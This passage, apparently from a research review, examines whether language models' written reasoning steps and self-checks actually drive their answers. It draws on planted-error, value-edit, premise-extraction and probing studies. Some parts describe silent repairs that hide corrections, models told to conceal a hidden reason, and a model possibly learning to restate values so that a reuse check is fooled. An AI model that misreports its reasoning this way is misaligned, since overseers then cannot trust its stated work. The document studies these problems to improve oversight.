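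Li and colleagues also have better evidence that the models didn't use these steps. In 1,733 solutions, they replaced the text of a flagged step with text from a flagged step in another solution. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the same replacement at a nearby or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. So the flagged text usually had no influence on the answer. As with the octagon, this doesn't show what the result of a check would have been if the answer had been wrong.

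Other results suggest that self-checking is sometimes more than show. When Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished solutions and had the model continue, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 27.5% to 77.5%. On a different logic task, the same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87.5% to 65.0%. Some of the gains may come from finishing incomplete answers rather than finding errors. Llama's accuracy on four-option multiple-choice science questions rose from 0% to 40%, but guessing alone would have scored about 25%.

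In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also read models' beliefs from their internal activations. They found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where those beliefs shifted a lot. This suggests that models usually change course because of real uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence about the much more common checks that end in agreement.

### Planting an error

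The direct way to find out whether a check tests a step is to make the step wrong and see whether the check reports the error. This is a kind of value edit, but the outcome measured is the check's result rather than the numbers that follow.

In the pens example, one would change step 1 to "12 × 7 = 82" and carry the 82 through the later sums, because an inconsistency between the lines could give the error away. Since the model wrote the original check about the correct value, one keeps only its opening, such as "Let me double-check 12 × 7", and has the model write the rest many times. "That's 84, not 82" reports the error, but "That's 82, correct" doesn't. Switching to 84 without mentioning the error doesn't count as reporting it either, even though it leads to the right answer. Running the same procedure with the correct step gives the rate of false alarms, the other number needed for the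 likelihood ratio of a pass.

None of the four main studies planted an error in the earlier steps and tested whether the model would then write a check that contradicted it. Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues planted no errors and observed only the models' own. Kang and colleagues' confirmatory class includes failed checks, where the model reaffirmed a wrong answer, but combines them with cases where the model rightly kept a right answer. Li and colleagues replaced the text of the flagged steps and left the earlier results unchanged. Zhao and colleagues came closest, because they put errors into the earlier steps and observed whether the model followed a correct check. But the model had written that check before the errors were added, so they measured whether it acted on a check that contradicted the planted error, not whether it would have written one.

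Two other studies plant errors and let the model respond. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps and false facts into models' own chains of thought, on problems that the models had solved. Most models nearly always recovered. Normally, about 15% of sentences in a chain expressed doubt, and this share rose sharply right after an insertion. As a control, the study also inserted correct steps. After one such step, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and went on. After a false fact in the same problem, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Both replies began with "Wait", but the verdict depended on whether the inserted text was true. Across the whole study, though, von Recum and colleagues counted expressions of doubt and correct final answers, not how often models reported the planted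 error, and inserting random characters also raised doubt.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own output or in the user's message. Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected the user's error but not their own. Their accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own output. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, and reasoning models showed little or no gap even without it. Phrases like "Wait" can therefore trigger a real correction. However, Tsui scored only final answers, so a model that corrected the error without saying so would also count as successful.

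Planted errors are probably easier for a model to catch than its own. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured how well a model could tell wrong answers from right ones, using the statistic d′, which is higher when the two are easier to tell apart. It was 1.78 for the model's own wrong answers and between 2.57 and 5.08 for wrong answers supplied by the researchers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had produced it. In the earlier example, a check caught 90% of errors and a pass had a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If that 90% applies to planted errors, and the odds of missing the model's own errors are 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, the ratio falls to between 4.6 and 2.

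*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring checks on errors that the models made themselves. It covers ten AI agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, so they can test their work as well as reread it. The agents tried to verify their finished work in 99.5% of cases. On average, their checks caught 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the right ones, so a right solution was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Only about half of the solutions that passed were right.

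## Can shared strings, or a careful reader, show that one step used another?

A labeler that can't rely on a model's own checks can still look for signs that later steps used an earlier result. The easiest sign to check is the result reappearing in a later calculation.

### A string-reuse check

The following procedure needs a parser but no further calls to a model:

1. Extract the values that the step produces, such as the number after an equals sign, and ignore the numbers that went into the calculation.
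2. Put all numbers into one format, so that "1,200" matches "1200" and "50%" matches "0.5".
3. Drop any value that already appears in the question, along with common small numbers such as 1, 2 and 10, because these are likely to turn up later anyway.
4. Go through the later steps in order. If a remaining value appears as an operand (a number that goes into a calculation), count the step as used. If a later calculation produces the value again first, count it as re-derived. Otherwise, count it as not used.

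In the pens example, the faulty step "12 × 7 = 82" produces 82, which isn't in the question. The check then gives these results for the four continuations:

| Continuation | Where "82" appears | Result of the check | Did the model use 82? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the wrong value | In the sum 82 + 45 | Used | Yes |
| Silent repair | Nowhere | Not used | No |
| Open repair | In "84, not 82" | Not used | No |
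| Repeats "82" but computes with 84 | In "Adding the 82 pens to the other 45" | Used | No |

The check looks for operands because a plain search for "82" would also have counted the open repair as use. The last continuation still passes this check, but redoing its arithmetic shows an error, since 82 + 45 is 127, not 129. Either the model didn't use 82 or it added wrongly, and in both cases the rollout shouldn't count in the step's favor. With the arithmetic checked too, none of the three rollouts that reached 99 supports step 1.

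If step 1 had correctly given 84, the last continuation would read "Adding the 84 pens to the other 45 gives 129". No search could show whether the model had carried 84 forward or worked it out again. The search can still help with labeling. If the model carries the stated value forward half the time and otherwise recomputes it, a right answer alone has, as before, a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose a correct value also reappears as an operand in 90% of continuations, while a wrong value reappears in 5% of those that recompute it. A right answer together with a reappearance then has a probability of 0.9 if the step is right and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 if it is wrong, so the ratio rises to 36.

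These rates are made up, but the reason for the increase applies generally. A silent repair usually replaces the old number, so when the answer is right, the wrong number is seldom still in use.

At the same rates, a right answer without the number is about 5 to 1 evidence against the step (0.475 to 0.1). This is because the later text probably contains a different value, not because the model failed to use the step. If correct values were missing from half of all continuations for reasons unrelated to their correctness, a missing value would be almost no evidence either way.

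### Accidental matches and misses

A string check can miss an error when two quantities share a value. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error with iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities each quantity depends on, and solutions name every quantity. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands when counting a manatee's organs still gets the right total. A string check would find 21 reused as expected, but the paper's checker compares names and rejects the step.

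Such matches are especially likely in iGSM because all arithmetic is modulo 23, which leaves only 23 possible values. If a solution contains 20 quantities and each is equally likely to take any of these values, a given quantity has a 57% chance of sharing its value with at least one other. Ordinary word problems have a wider range of values, but small round numbers are common in them.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on valid solutions only. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Redoing the arithmetic would not have exposed these errors, and a string check could have caught them only when the wrong quantity had a different value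 from the right one.

Restatement causes false matches too. A model may write "we have 84 pens and 45 pens" before trying another approach, and a parser can easily mistake this for a sum. A model under training pressure could also learn to restate values on purpose. Re-derivation causes a false match when the model recomputes a value without writing out the calculation, because the number looks as if it came from the earlier step.

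The check also misses cases where a later step does use an earlier result. A later step might refer to 84 as "seven dozen", or the model might define A = 12 × 7 and then write A + 45. Algebra can also remove the number, as when 84 + 45 − 30 is rewritten as 3 × (28 + 15 − 10). Many steps in harder mathematics produce no number to search for, such as a step establishing that *n* is even or that two cases cover every possibility.

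No published study appears to have tested string reuse as a filter for step labels. Two related methods use word overlap but interpret it in opposite ways. *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Efficient and Effective LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts a step as redundant if its conclusion shares more than 70% of its three-word sequences with an earlier conclusion. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* treats overlap as a sign that steps are connected. It builds a graph from five sampled solutions and weights each link between steps by a language model's confidence (70%) and the steps' shared vocabulary (30%). Neither result shows how often shared text means that one step used another.

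A fairly simple direct test would be to run Monte Carlo labeling on the ProcessBench solutions, whose first errors are already known, and count a successful rollout only if it passes the string check. Comparing the labels with and without this filter would show how many false confirmations it removes and how many correct steps lose support.

### Asking a reader for the premises

A language model that reads the solution can trace "seven dozen" or the symbol A to the step it came from. It can also detect that the 84 in a silent repair doesn't come from any earlier step. Mukherjee and colleagues require a step's premises to form a minimal set of earlier steps. They tested two ways of extracting premises from ordinary solutions, without requiring the solver to declare them formally.

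In the aggregative approach, the reader sees the question, all earlier steps and the current step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the dyadic approach, the reader judges each pair of steps separately. A 20-step solution takes 190 queries with the dyadic approach and at most 20 with the aggregative one.

Mukherjee and colleagues used solutions by the small model Llama 3.1 8B to problems from four mathematics datasets. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premises, and the researchers disagreed with 4 of the 71 premise annotations they reviewed. With the aggregative approach, GPT-4o found 94% of the reference premises on GSM8K and 90% on the harder MATH problems. Of the premises it listed, 86% were in the reference on GSM8K and 69% on MATH. Smaller models did worse. Qwen 2.5 7B found 64% of the reference premises on GSM8K and 60% on MATH.

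The dyadic approach took more computation and gave worse results overall. On correct GSM8K solutions, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 94% to 99% but lowered its precision from 89% to 75%. Readers often marked indirect dependencies as premises. In the pens example, the step 129 − 30 = 99 uses 129 directly and 84 only through the sum that produced 129, but a reader shown only the pair may well link 84 to the final subtraction.

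Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify while an extra one does no harm. But extra links do cause harm when the aim is to decide whether a continuation used a step, because they make a rollout that bypassed the step look as if it had relied on it. At a precision of 69%, roughly three in ten of the listed links were absent from the reference.

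The reader's instructions also affect which links it reports. The prompt in *Thought Anchors* asks for indirect dependencies, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as mistakes, and tells the reader to make sure that a path leads from earlier sentences to the final answer. The second instruction is reasonable for mapping how the steps of a solution connect, but it encourages the reader to supply a link even where the model started afresh. A prompt for finding bypassed steps should omit it.

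### Judging a step on its premises

Extracted premises can also help find errors. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two procedures for finding them. In the baseline, a model read the whole solution up to a step and classified the step as correct, wrong or an accumulation error. In the other, the model checked the step alone for mathematical errors and checked it against its premises for logical errors. A program then followed the premise links and marked every otherwise valid step with a faulty premise as an accumulation error.

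For GPT-4o, average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. The results for flawed GSM8K solutions show where the improvement came from:

| Model and procedure | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
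| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Much of the gain is on accumulation errors. A labeler that stops at the first wrong step doesn't need to classify these, so the gains of 7 and 14 points on wrong steps are more relevant. Accuracy on correct steps fell by 2 to 8 points. It fell further on correct MATH solutions, from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 8B did worse overall on MATH with premises than with the full context.

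Besides the context, the comparison also changed how the task was divided. The baseline had to choose among all the error types in a single query, while the alternative used separate questions and left accumulation errors to a program. Some of the improvement may therefore come from splitting up the task. Better premises would probably add little for GPT-4o, since replacing its own premises with the reference ones changed its accuracy by between −1 and +3.5 points on the four datasets.

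Later work uses the same basic approach. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a model reads everything before a step and lists the step's premises, and a symbolic solver then checks whether the step is consistent with them. *FaithformBench* (2026) found missing and redundant dependencies in graphs that a language model had extracted, but no omission serious enough to invalidate a step. That study used only error-free solutions, though, and flawed or repaired ones may be harder to map.

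Readers can notice many breaks between steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) took correct solutions and replaced one middle step with a plausible but logically inconsistent one. It left the later steps unchanged, so they still continued from the original step, much as they would after a silent repair. Three LLM judges all caught 79.8% of these changes. However, the new step also conflicted with the one before it, so a judge could detect the problem without noticing that the later steps did not use the new step.

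### What readers miss about influence

All these references come from reading, so they measure whether one reader agrees with another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, compared readers' judgments with the effect of deleting a step. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B write a chain of thought for each of 15 GSM8K problems. They then deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model rewrite a later target sentence. They ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a change. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the target.

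Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question showed the chain up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. They did better on DeepSeek-R1's text (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). Pooling the answers helped only somewhat. The most popular choice was right on 40% of all the questions, and also on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed.

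The low score is weaker evidence about the use of values than it appears. In one question, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it changed what the model wrote next. The sentence that gives the 60 meters has no measured influence, because the model could still read the number in the problem when that sentence was deleted. Many of the targets are planning remarks or restatements, partly because the questions covered only the first 20 sentences of each chain.

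Deletion can also miss a real source. In a question about a dance class, the chain calculates that 20 − 4 = 16 students remain, repeats the 16 in the next sentence, and later divides 16 by 4. Deleting the calculation had no measured effect on the division, because the model could get the number from the repetition. A reader who correctly traces the 16 back to the subtraction would therefore be wrong to predict that deleting the subtraction affects the division. Levy and colleagues show that people are bad at predicting how a deletion affects the next sentence. Whether people or language models can recognize which value a calculation uses is a separate question, and that task is probably easier.

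Liu and colleagues, in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared a reader's graph with the model's predictions without asking for new text. A language model first listed a minimal set of premises for each step. For every token in the step, Liu and colleagues then calculated the solver's next-token probabilities in three conditions: with all earlier steps in view, with only the listed premises, and with no earlier steps. The question and the beginning of the current step were always present. Let $p_{\text{all}}$, $p_{\text{prem}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ be the three sets of probabilities. Then

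$$D_1=\sum_{\text{tokens}} \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{all}}\,\|\,p_{\text{prem}}), \qquad D_2=\sum_{\text{tokens}} \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{prem}}\,\|\,p_{\text{none}})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $D_2$ captures the influence of the listed premises, and $D_1$ captures what the other earlier steps add. The share of the model's dependence that lies outside the graph is $D_1/(D_1+D_2)$.

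For Qwen3-30B, this share was 17.7% on MATH, 19.7% on a set of olympiad-level problems and 26.0% on questions that require combining several facts. Yet the MATH graphs that Liu and colleagues extracted with three different language models agreed closely, with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95 for their links. Readers can therefore agree closely and still miss some of what the model relies on.

These percentages are not the share of links that the readers got wrong, because the measure covers every token, and an earlier step can contribute to $D_1$ by influencing the notation or the choice of words. The graph also lists only one minimal set of premises, so if a solution states 84 twice, the model may rely on the copy that the reader left out. For the final answer, the share was much lower, between 2.9% and 5.5%. On MATH, it rose from 3.1% to 5.0% when Liu and colleagues gave the model a hidden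 reason for its answer, by telling it that an expert endorsed the answer and that it must not mention this.

### Values that are readable inside the model

Finding a value in the model's internal state does not by itself show that the model used it. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, to read a value from that state. Even if a probe can read 82 while the model is writing the next sum, the state may contain 82 only because the number appeared earlier in the text.

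Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested this with groups of ten prompts that differed only in one digit, so any difference between the internal states at the end of the prompts must come from that digit. A probe that compared the prompts within a group identified the digit 79% to 97% of the time on average, depending on the model. It could also identify a number from an irrelevant sentence, and even a color word. Ordinary probes, which take one prompt at a time, identified the digit only 12% to 27% of the time in the same experiment, so a failed probe doesn't show that a value is absent either.

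Shalev Merin tested what a model uses by replacing parts of its state with the corresponding parts from another problem. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to work out an intermediate value from two digits in the prompt and write it down. At the end of the equation that defined this value, swapping only the representation of the copied digit changed the value the model later wrote in 96% of cases. Swapping the representation of the intermediate value, after removing any overlap with the copied digit, changed the written value in only 2%. The apparent early calculation that a probe might have detected was mostly a copy of the input.

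Even a value that the model infers rather than copies can be readable at a position where the model doesn't use it. Shalev Merin asked the same model for the capital of a given city's country without naming the country, so the model had to identify it. At the last word of the prompt, the country was readable with 92% to 100% accuracy in the middle and later layers, but replacing the model's entire state there, through layer 20, didn't change the answer. At the city's name, replacing only the representation of the country with another country's switched the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of cases.

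## What does changing an intermediate value show?

Shalev Merin tested which values a model used by changing its internal state. A value edit applies the same idea to the written text, so it works for any model that can continue a partly written chain of thought. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a value that a step produces and that the final answer depends on, such as the 84 in "12 × 7 = 84".
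2. Replace it with another plausible value, such as 94, and work out the answer that would follow. In the pens example, this is 94 + 45 − 30 = 109.
3. Delete everything after the edited step and have the model continue from there several times.
4. Have the model continue equally often from the unedited step, as a baseline.
5. Compare the answers. If the model uses the stated value, its answer should move from 99 to 109.

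*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, uses the notation $do(s_k = s'_k)$ from causal inference for such edits. The auditor sets step $k$ to $s'_k$, regardless of what the model would have written there, and the model then regenerates all later steps. If the original later steps stayed in place, the model could copy the 99 from them.

A labeler would use this test on steps that may already be wrong. Suppose a problem requires adding 15 to 12 × 7. A step reads "12 × 7 = 82", but a rollout from it still reaches the correct answer, 99. The labeler changes 82 to 92, which should lead to 107 if the model uses the value. If the continuations still reach 99, the model isn't relying on the step, and the original rollout shouldn't count as evidence that the step is correct.

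The share of continuations that reach the predicted answer estimates *u*, the chance that the model carries the stated value forward, and this gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio 1/(1 − *u*). The estimate is rough when there are only a few continuations. If none of eight reaches the predicted answer, *u* could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level, and the ratio as high as 1.45. If all eight do, *u* is at least 69% and the ratio at least 3.2 at the same confidence level.

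### Why the answer should match a prediction

A looser test that counted any change in the answer as a sign of use could overstate dependence, because answers also change for other reasons. If the model reaches 99 in only 80% of its unedited continuations, this test would count 20% of the edited ones as dependent even if the model never uses the step. An edit can also cause an error without the model using the new value. Neither ordinary variation nor such an error is likely to produce exactly 109.

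*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) distinguishes these cases. Its tasks are chains of lookups in an invented knowledge base, where every altered entity leads to a known final answer. The study classifies each run by whether the answer changes to the one the alteration implies, changes to something else, or stays the same. It patches models' internal activations, but the same scoring works for edited text.

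It is better still to predict every later line as well as the answer. In one of Yee and colleagues' problems, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. They changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in the first two places it appeared. The model then gave Daisy $173, which follows from the edit, but went back to $125 for Samantha when adding up the total and got $398. The correct total is $400, and using the edited value throughout would have given $396. A test for any change in the total would count the edited value as used, and a test for the predicted total would count it as unused. In fact, the model used it to calculate Daisy's amount but not as Samantha's amount in the total.

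Where the edited text ends also matters. In another of their examples, the edit changed 15 sets of yogurts to 16 and stopped right after the number. The model extended the number to "16.5 sets" and correctly calculated a cost of $82.50 from that, rather than the $80 the edit implied. Ending the edited text after the unit or at the end of the sentence would avoid this.

Some edits can't change the answer. If the question were whether the shop received more than 100 pens, the answer would be yes whether the intermediate value was 84 or 94. Yee and colleagues therefore checked by hand that each edit would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through. They discarded edits to step numbers and to names such as "horse #7".

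### What each outcome means for the label

The continuations of an edited step fall into four groups:

| Outcome | Text after "12 × 7 = 94" | Answer | What it implies for the original step, "12 × 7 = 84" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 94 + 45 = 139, and 139 − 30 = 109 | 109 | The model uses the stated value, so reaching the right answer supports the step |
| Open repair | 12 × 7 is 84, not 94; so 84 + 45 = 129, and 129 − 30 = 99 | 99 | The model tests the step, so a continuation that raises no objection supports it |
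| Silent repair | 84 + 45 = 129, and 129 − 30 = 99 | 99 | The model reaches the right answer either way, so the answer is no support |
| Confusion | 94 + 45 = 139, and 139 − 45 = 94 | 94 | The edit disturbed the model, so this continuation settles nothing |

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the altered step, since a model that writes "84, not 94" must have read the 94. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) measures a step's importance by replacing it with a corrupted one and recording how often new continuations fail. It interprets a low score as a sign that the step may be redundant. That may be right if the continuations bypass the step, but a model that carefully checks every step would also recover often and so produce low scores. If the model recovers without mentioning the error, it may have bypassed the step, or it may have noticed the error and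 corrected it silently.

The four outcomes also provide a better likelihood ratio for labeling. Suppose a labeler adopts Xie and colleagues' rule and counts open repairs as failures. Among the continuations of a wrong step, only the silent repairs then succeed. If they make up a share *s*, and a rollout from a right step succeeds with probability *p*, the ratio is

$$\frac{p}{s}$$

When a completer reports the errors it fixes, those repairs no longer weaken the evidence. This makes it much more useful than one that fixes errors silently, even if both reach the right answer equally often.

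### Early experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed two tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They applied both to a 175-billion-parameter model answering eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences.

In the early-answering test, they cut the chain after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer straight away. In the added-mistake test, another language model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. For each test, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain was in place, and used the area over this curve as a score. It is 0 if the answer never changes and rises as changes become more frequent. Four of the eight sets show the range:

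| Questions | Early answering | Added mistake | Accuracy without / with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% / 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% / 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% / 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% / 96% |

The model hardly needed its reasoning to answer easy science questions. The logic questions show that a model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely helps.

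The added-mistake score was higher on all eight sets. Perhaps a mistake can mislead a model even on a question it could have answered directly. But the test also has the model rewrite the rest of the chain, so some answers would probably have changed without any mistake. Since Lanham and colleagues counted every changed answer and didn't predict which answer the mistake would produce, the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

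One of their examples shows that multiple choice can also hide a model's use of an edited value. In the original chain, the model calculated 24% of 30% and chose 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, which the test counted as a change. But 6% is slightly closer to 7.2% than to 4.67%, so if the model had chosen the nearest option, the test would have recorded no change even though the model had used the edited number.

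On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. This fits the earlier point that stronger models more often recover from a wrong step when completing the reasoning.

Yee and colleagues' 2024 study came closer to the value edit described above. They raised or lowered a number by 1 to 3, discarded the text after it, and sorted the recoveries by hand. The table gives their GSM8K results for edits to newly calculated values, as shares of all continuations. The last two columns convert these shares into likelihood ratios, assuming that a right step always leads to the right answer without an objection.

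| Model | No recovery | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | Ratio from a right answer alone | Ratio if faithful recoveries don't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21.4% | 51.8% | 26.8% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.5% | 3.2% | 66.4% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.8% | 1.1% | 41.1% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-4 would be the least useful completer of the three if we looked only at answers, because it recovered most often. It becomes the most useful once its faithful recoveries are excluded. Reading the text for corrections would hardly help with the other two models, since they almost never made any.

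GPT-4's 3.7 is probably too high, though. Yee and colleagues' "faithful" category includes explicit corrections, but also continuations in which the model redid the calculation or stated the right value directly after the error, without saying that anything was wrong. A labeler looking for explicit corrections would miss these and count them as evidence for the step.

Recovery also depended on where the error was. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of edits to a number that the question or earlier text had already given correctly, and from 79% of edits to a newly calculated number. When the first two appearances of a newly calculated number were both changed to the wrong value, recovery fell to 26%. A model seems much less likely to recover from a wrong value once the text has repeated it. This may help to explain why Monte Carlo labels often mark an error a little late. A rollout that starts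 right after the error can still recover, but one that starts a few steps later continues from text that already uses the wrong value.

### How reasoning models respond

Models with reasoning training recover even more often. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine of them with seven kinds of edit, none of which simply replaced a number:

| Type | Edits |
|---|---|
| Harmless | A correct step written by another model; a paraphrase of the whole chain so far |
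| Neutral | Random characters scattered through the latest step; a Wikipedia paragraph in its place |
| Misleading | A wrong step; a false mathematical fact; the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic |

They made each edit at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the chain, and sampled eight continuations each time. On logic problems with a wrong step 30% of the way through, the smallest model still reached the right answer in 63.4% of continuations, and the other eight models did so in 94.2% to 99.8%. Even after five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, the two most robust models were right 99.1% of the time.

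If these rates applied to the errors that a labeler has to find, a right answer from one of the stronger models would provide almost no evidence. But the rates probably overstate how often a model would recover from a value edit. The wrong step was added to a sound chain, so the model could recover by ignoring it. But a value edit removes the right value, so the model has to work it out again.

A language model wrote the "wrong" steps, so some of them may not have been wrong, either. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The study's example of a wrong step for this problem sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct. Lanham and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because their method produced a plausible mistake "at least 80% of the time". A value edit is easier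 to check, since a program can confirm, for example, that 12 × 7 isn't 94.

The length of the continuations helps show whether models that recover have read the step. For eight of the nine models, the chain grew more after a wrong step than after a correct step written by another model, by between 3 and 18 percentage points of its original length. With QwQ-32B, for example, a wrong step made the chain 16% longer and a correct one 8%. So these models evidently read the inserted step and responded to the error, even though they nearly always gave the same answer in the end. (The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after either kind of step.) A labeler could use the same comparison to interpret a silent repair. If continuations after the edit are clearly longer or express more doubt than the baseline ones, the model probably noticed the wrong value.

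In another experiment, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue from another's edited chain, and counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations were right. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued from the smallest model's chain, while the smallest model recovered on only 67.1% when it continued from QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depended mostly on the model that continued the chain, and hardly on the model that had written it. If a labeler checks a step by having a different model continue the chain, the result will show whether that model uses the value, which may differ from what the original model did.

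### Silent repairs in unedited text

All of these errors were planted, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for errors in unedited text. Five models without reasoning training solved problems from GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then searched the solutions with correct answers for mistakes that a later step had corrected without comment, and re-examined each candidate separately.

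It flagged at most 0.12% of the correct solutions on GSM8K, between 0.44% and 2.07% on MATH, and between 0.22% and 2.14% on MMLU. The paper presents this as a negative result, since the models may have remembered the answers.

The result is less reassuring for step labels. A wrong step gets the same undeserved credit whether the model recalculates the right value or remembers it. Monte Carlo labeling also credits wrong steps that the solution never used, which the search left out. The rates are shares of all solutions with right answers, most of which probably contain no wrong step. In ProcessBench, 18.8% of the MATH solutions with right answers contained one. If that figure held for these models, a rate of 2% would mean that they had silently corrected an error in about one in nine of the right-answer solutions that contained one.

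One flagged case is a clear silent repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out when Bernadette should leave for a film premiere to arrive before Wayne. It wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before he arrives, changed this to 21 minutes in the next step without comment, and reached the right answer. In another case, GPT-4o wrote "y = 2 × y" for a quantity that should be twice 70, and later calculated 2 × 70 correctly. The equation looks more like a slip in notation than a mistake about the quantity.

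### Is edited text a fair test?

A model might respond differently to an edited value because it can tell that someone else wrote it. Two studies from June 2026 measured how well models notice these edits and found rather different results.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning that favored the option the model normally rejects. They then asked the model whether all of the text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It never wrongly flagged its own text, so this score means it caught about 35% of the insertions. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy rose to 96%.

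In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models on science, general knowledge and competition mathematics. They altered half of the chains of thought and warned the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was mostly only a little above 50%, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain. Without the warning, accuracy was no better than chance.

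The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested also detected almost nothing, and Napa and colleagues couldn't test closed models, whose hidden reasoning can't be edited. Wang and colleagues worked around this by putting the inserted reasoning in Claude's visible reply, inside a tag that marked it as thinking. Claude rarely writes such a tag when answering casual questions. In 97% of the cases where it detected inserted reasoning, it cited something odd about the structure, usually this tag. It would probably detect a single altered number much less often.

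The two studies differ on whether models recognize their own writing. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models detected more insertions when another model had reworded them, which suggests some sensitivity to style. Napa and colleagues found that their models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's chain as to their own. The difference may again come from the models tested.

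Neither study changed a number in a calculation. The nearest equivalent is Napa and colleagues' insertion of a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning. With this insertion, detection fell well below chance. In a separate test, models knew that a chain had been altered and had to find where. They located an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. These models are therefore unlikely to recognize an altered number in otherwise unchanged text as tampering.

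However, a model can depart from inserted text without suspecting tampering. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of the cases with inserted reasoning, and in about a third of these it didn't acknowledge the change. Across models, how often they detected an insertion was almost uncorrelated with how often they resisted it. Resistance depended on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice. Similarly, a model may return from 94 to 84 because its own calculation supports 84, and would do the same if it had written the 94 itself.

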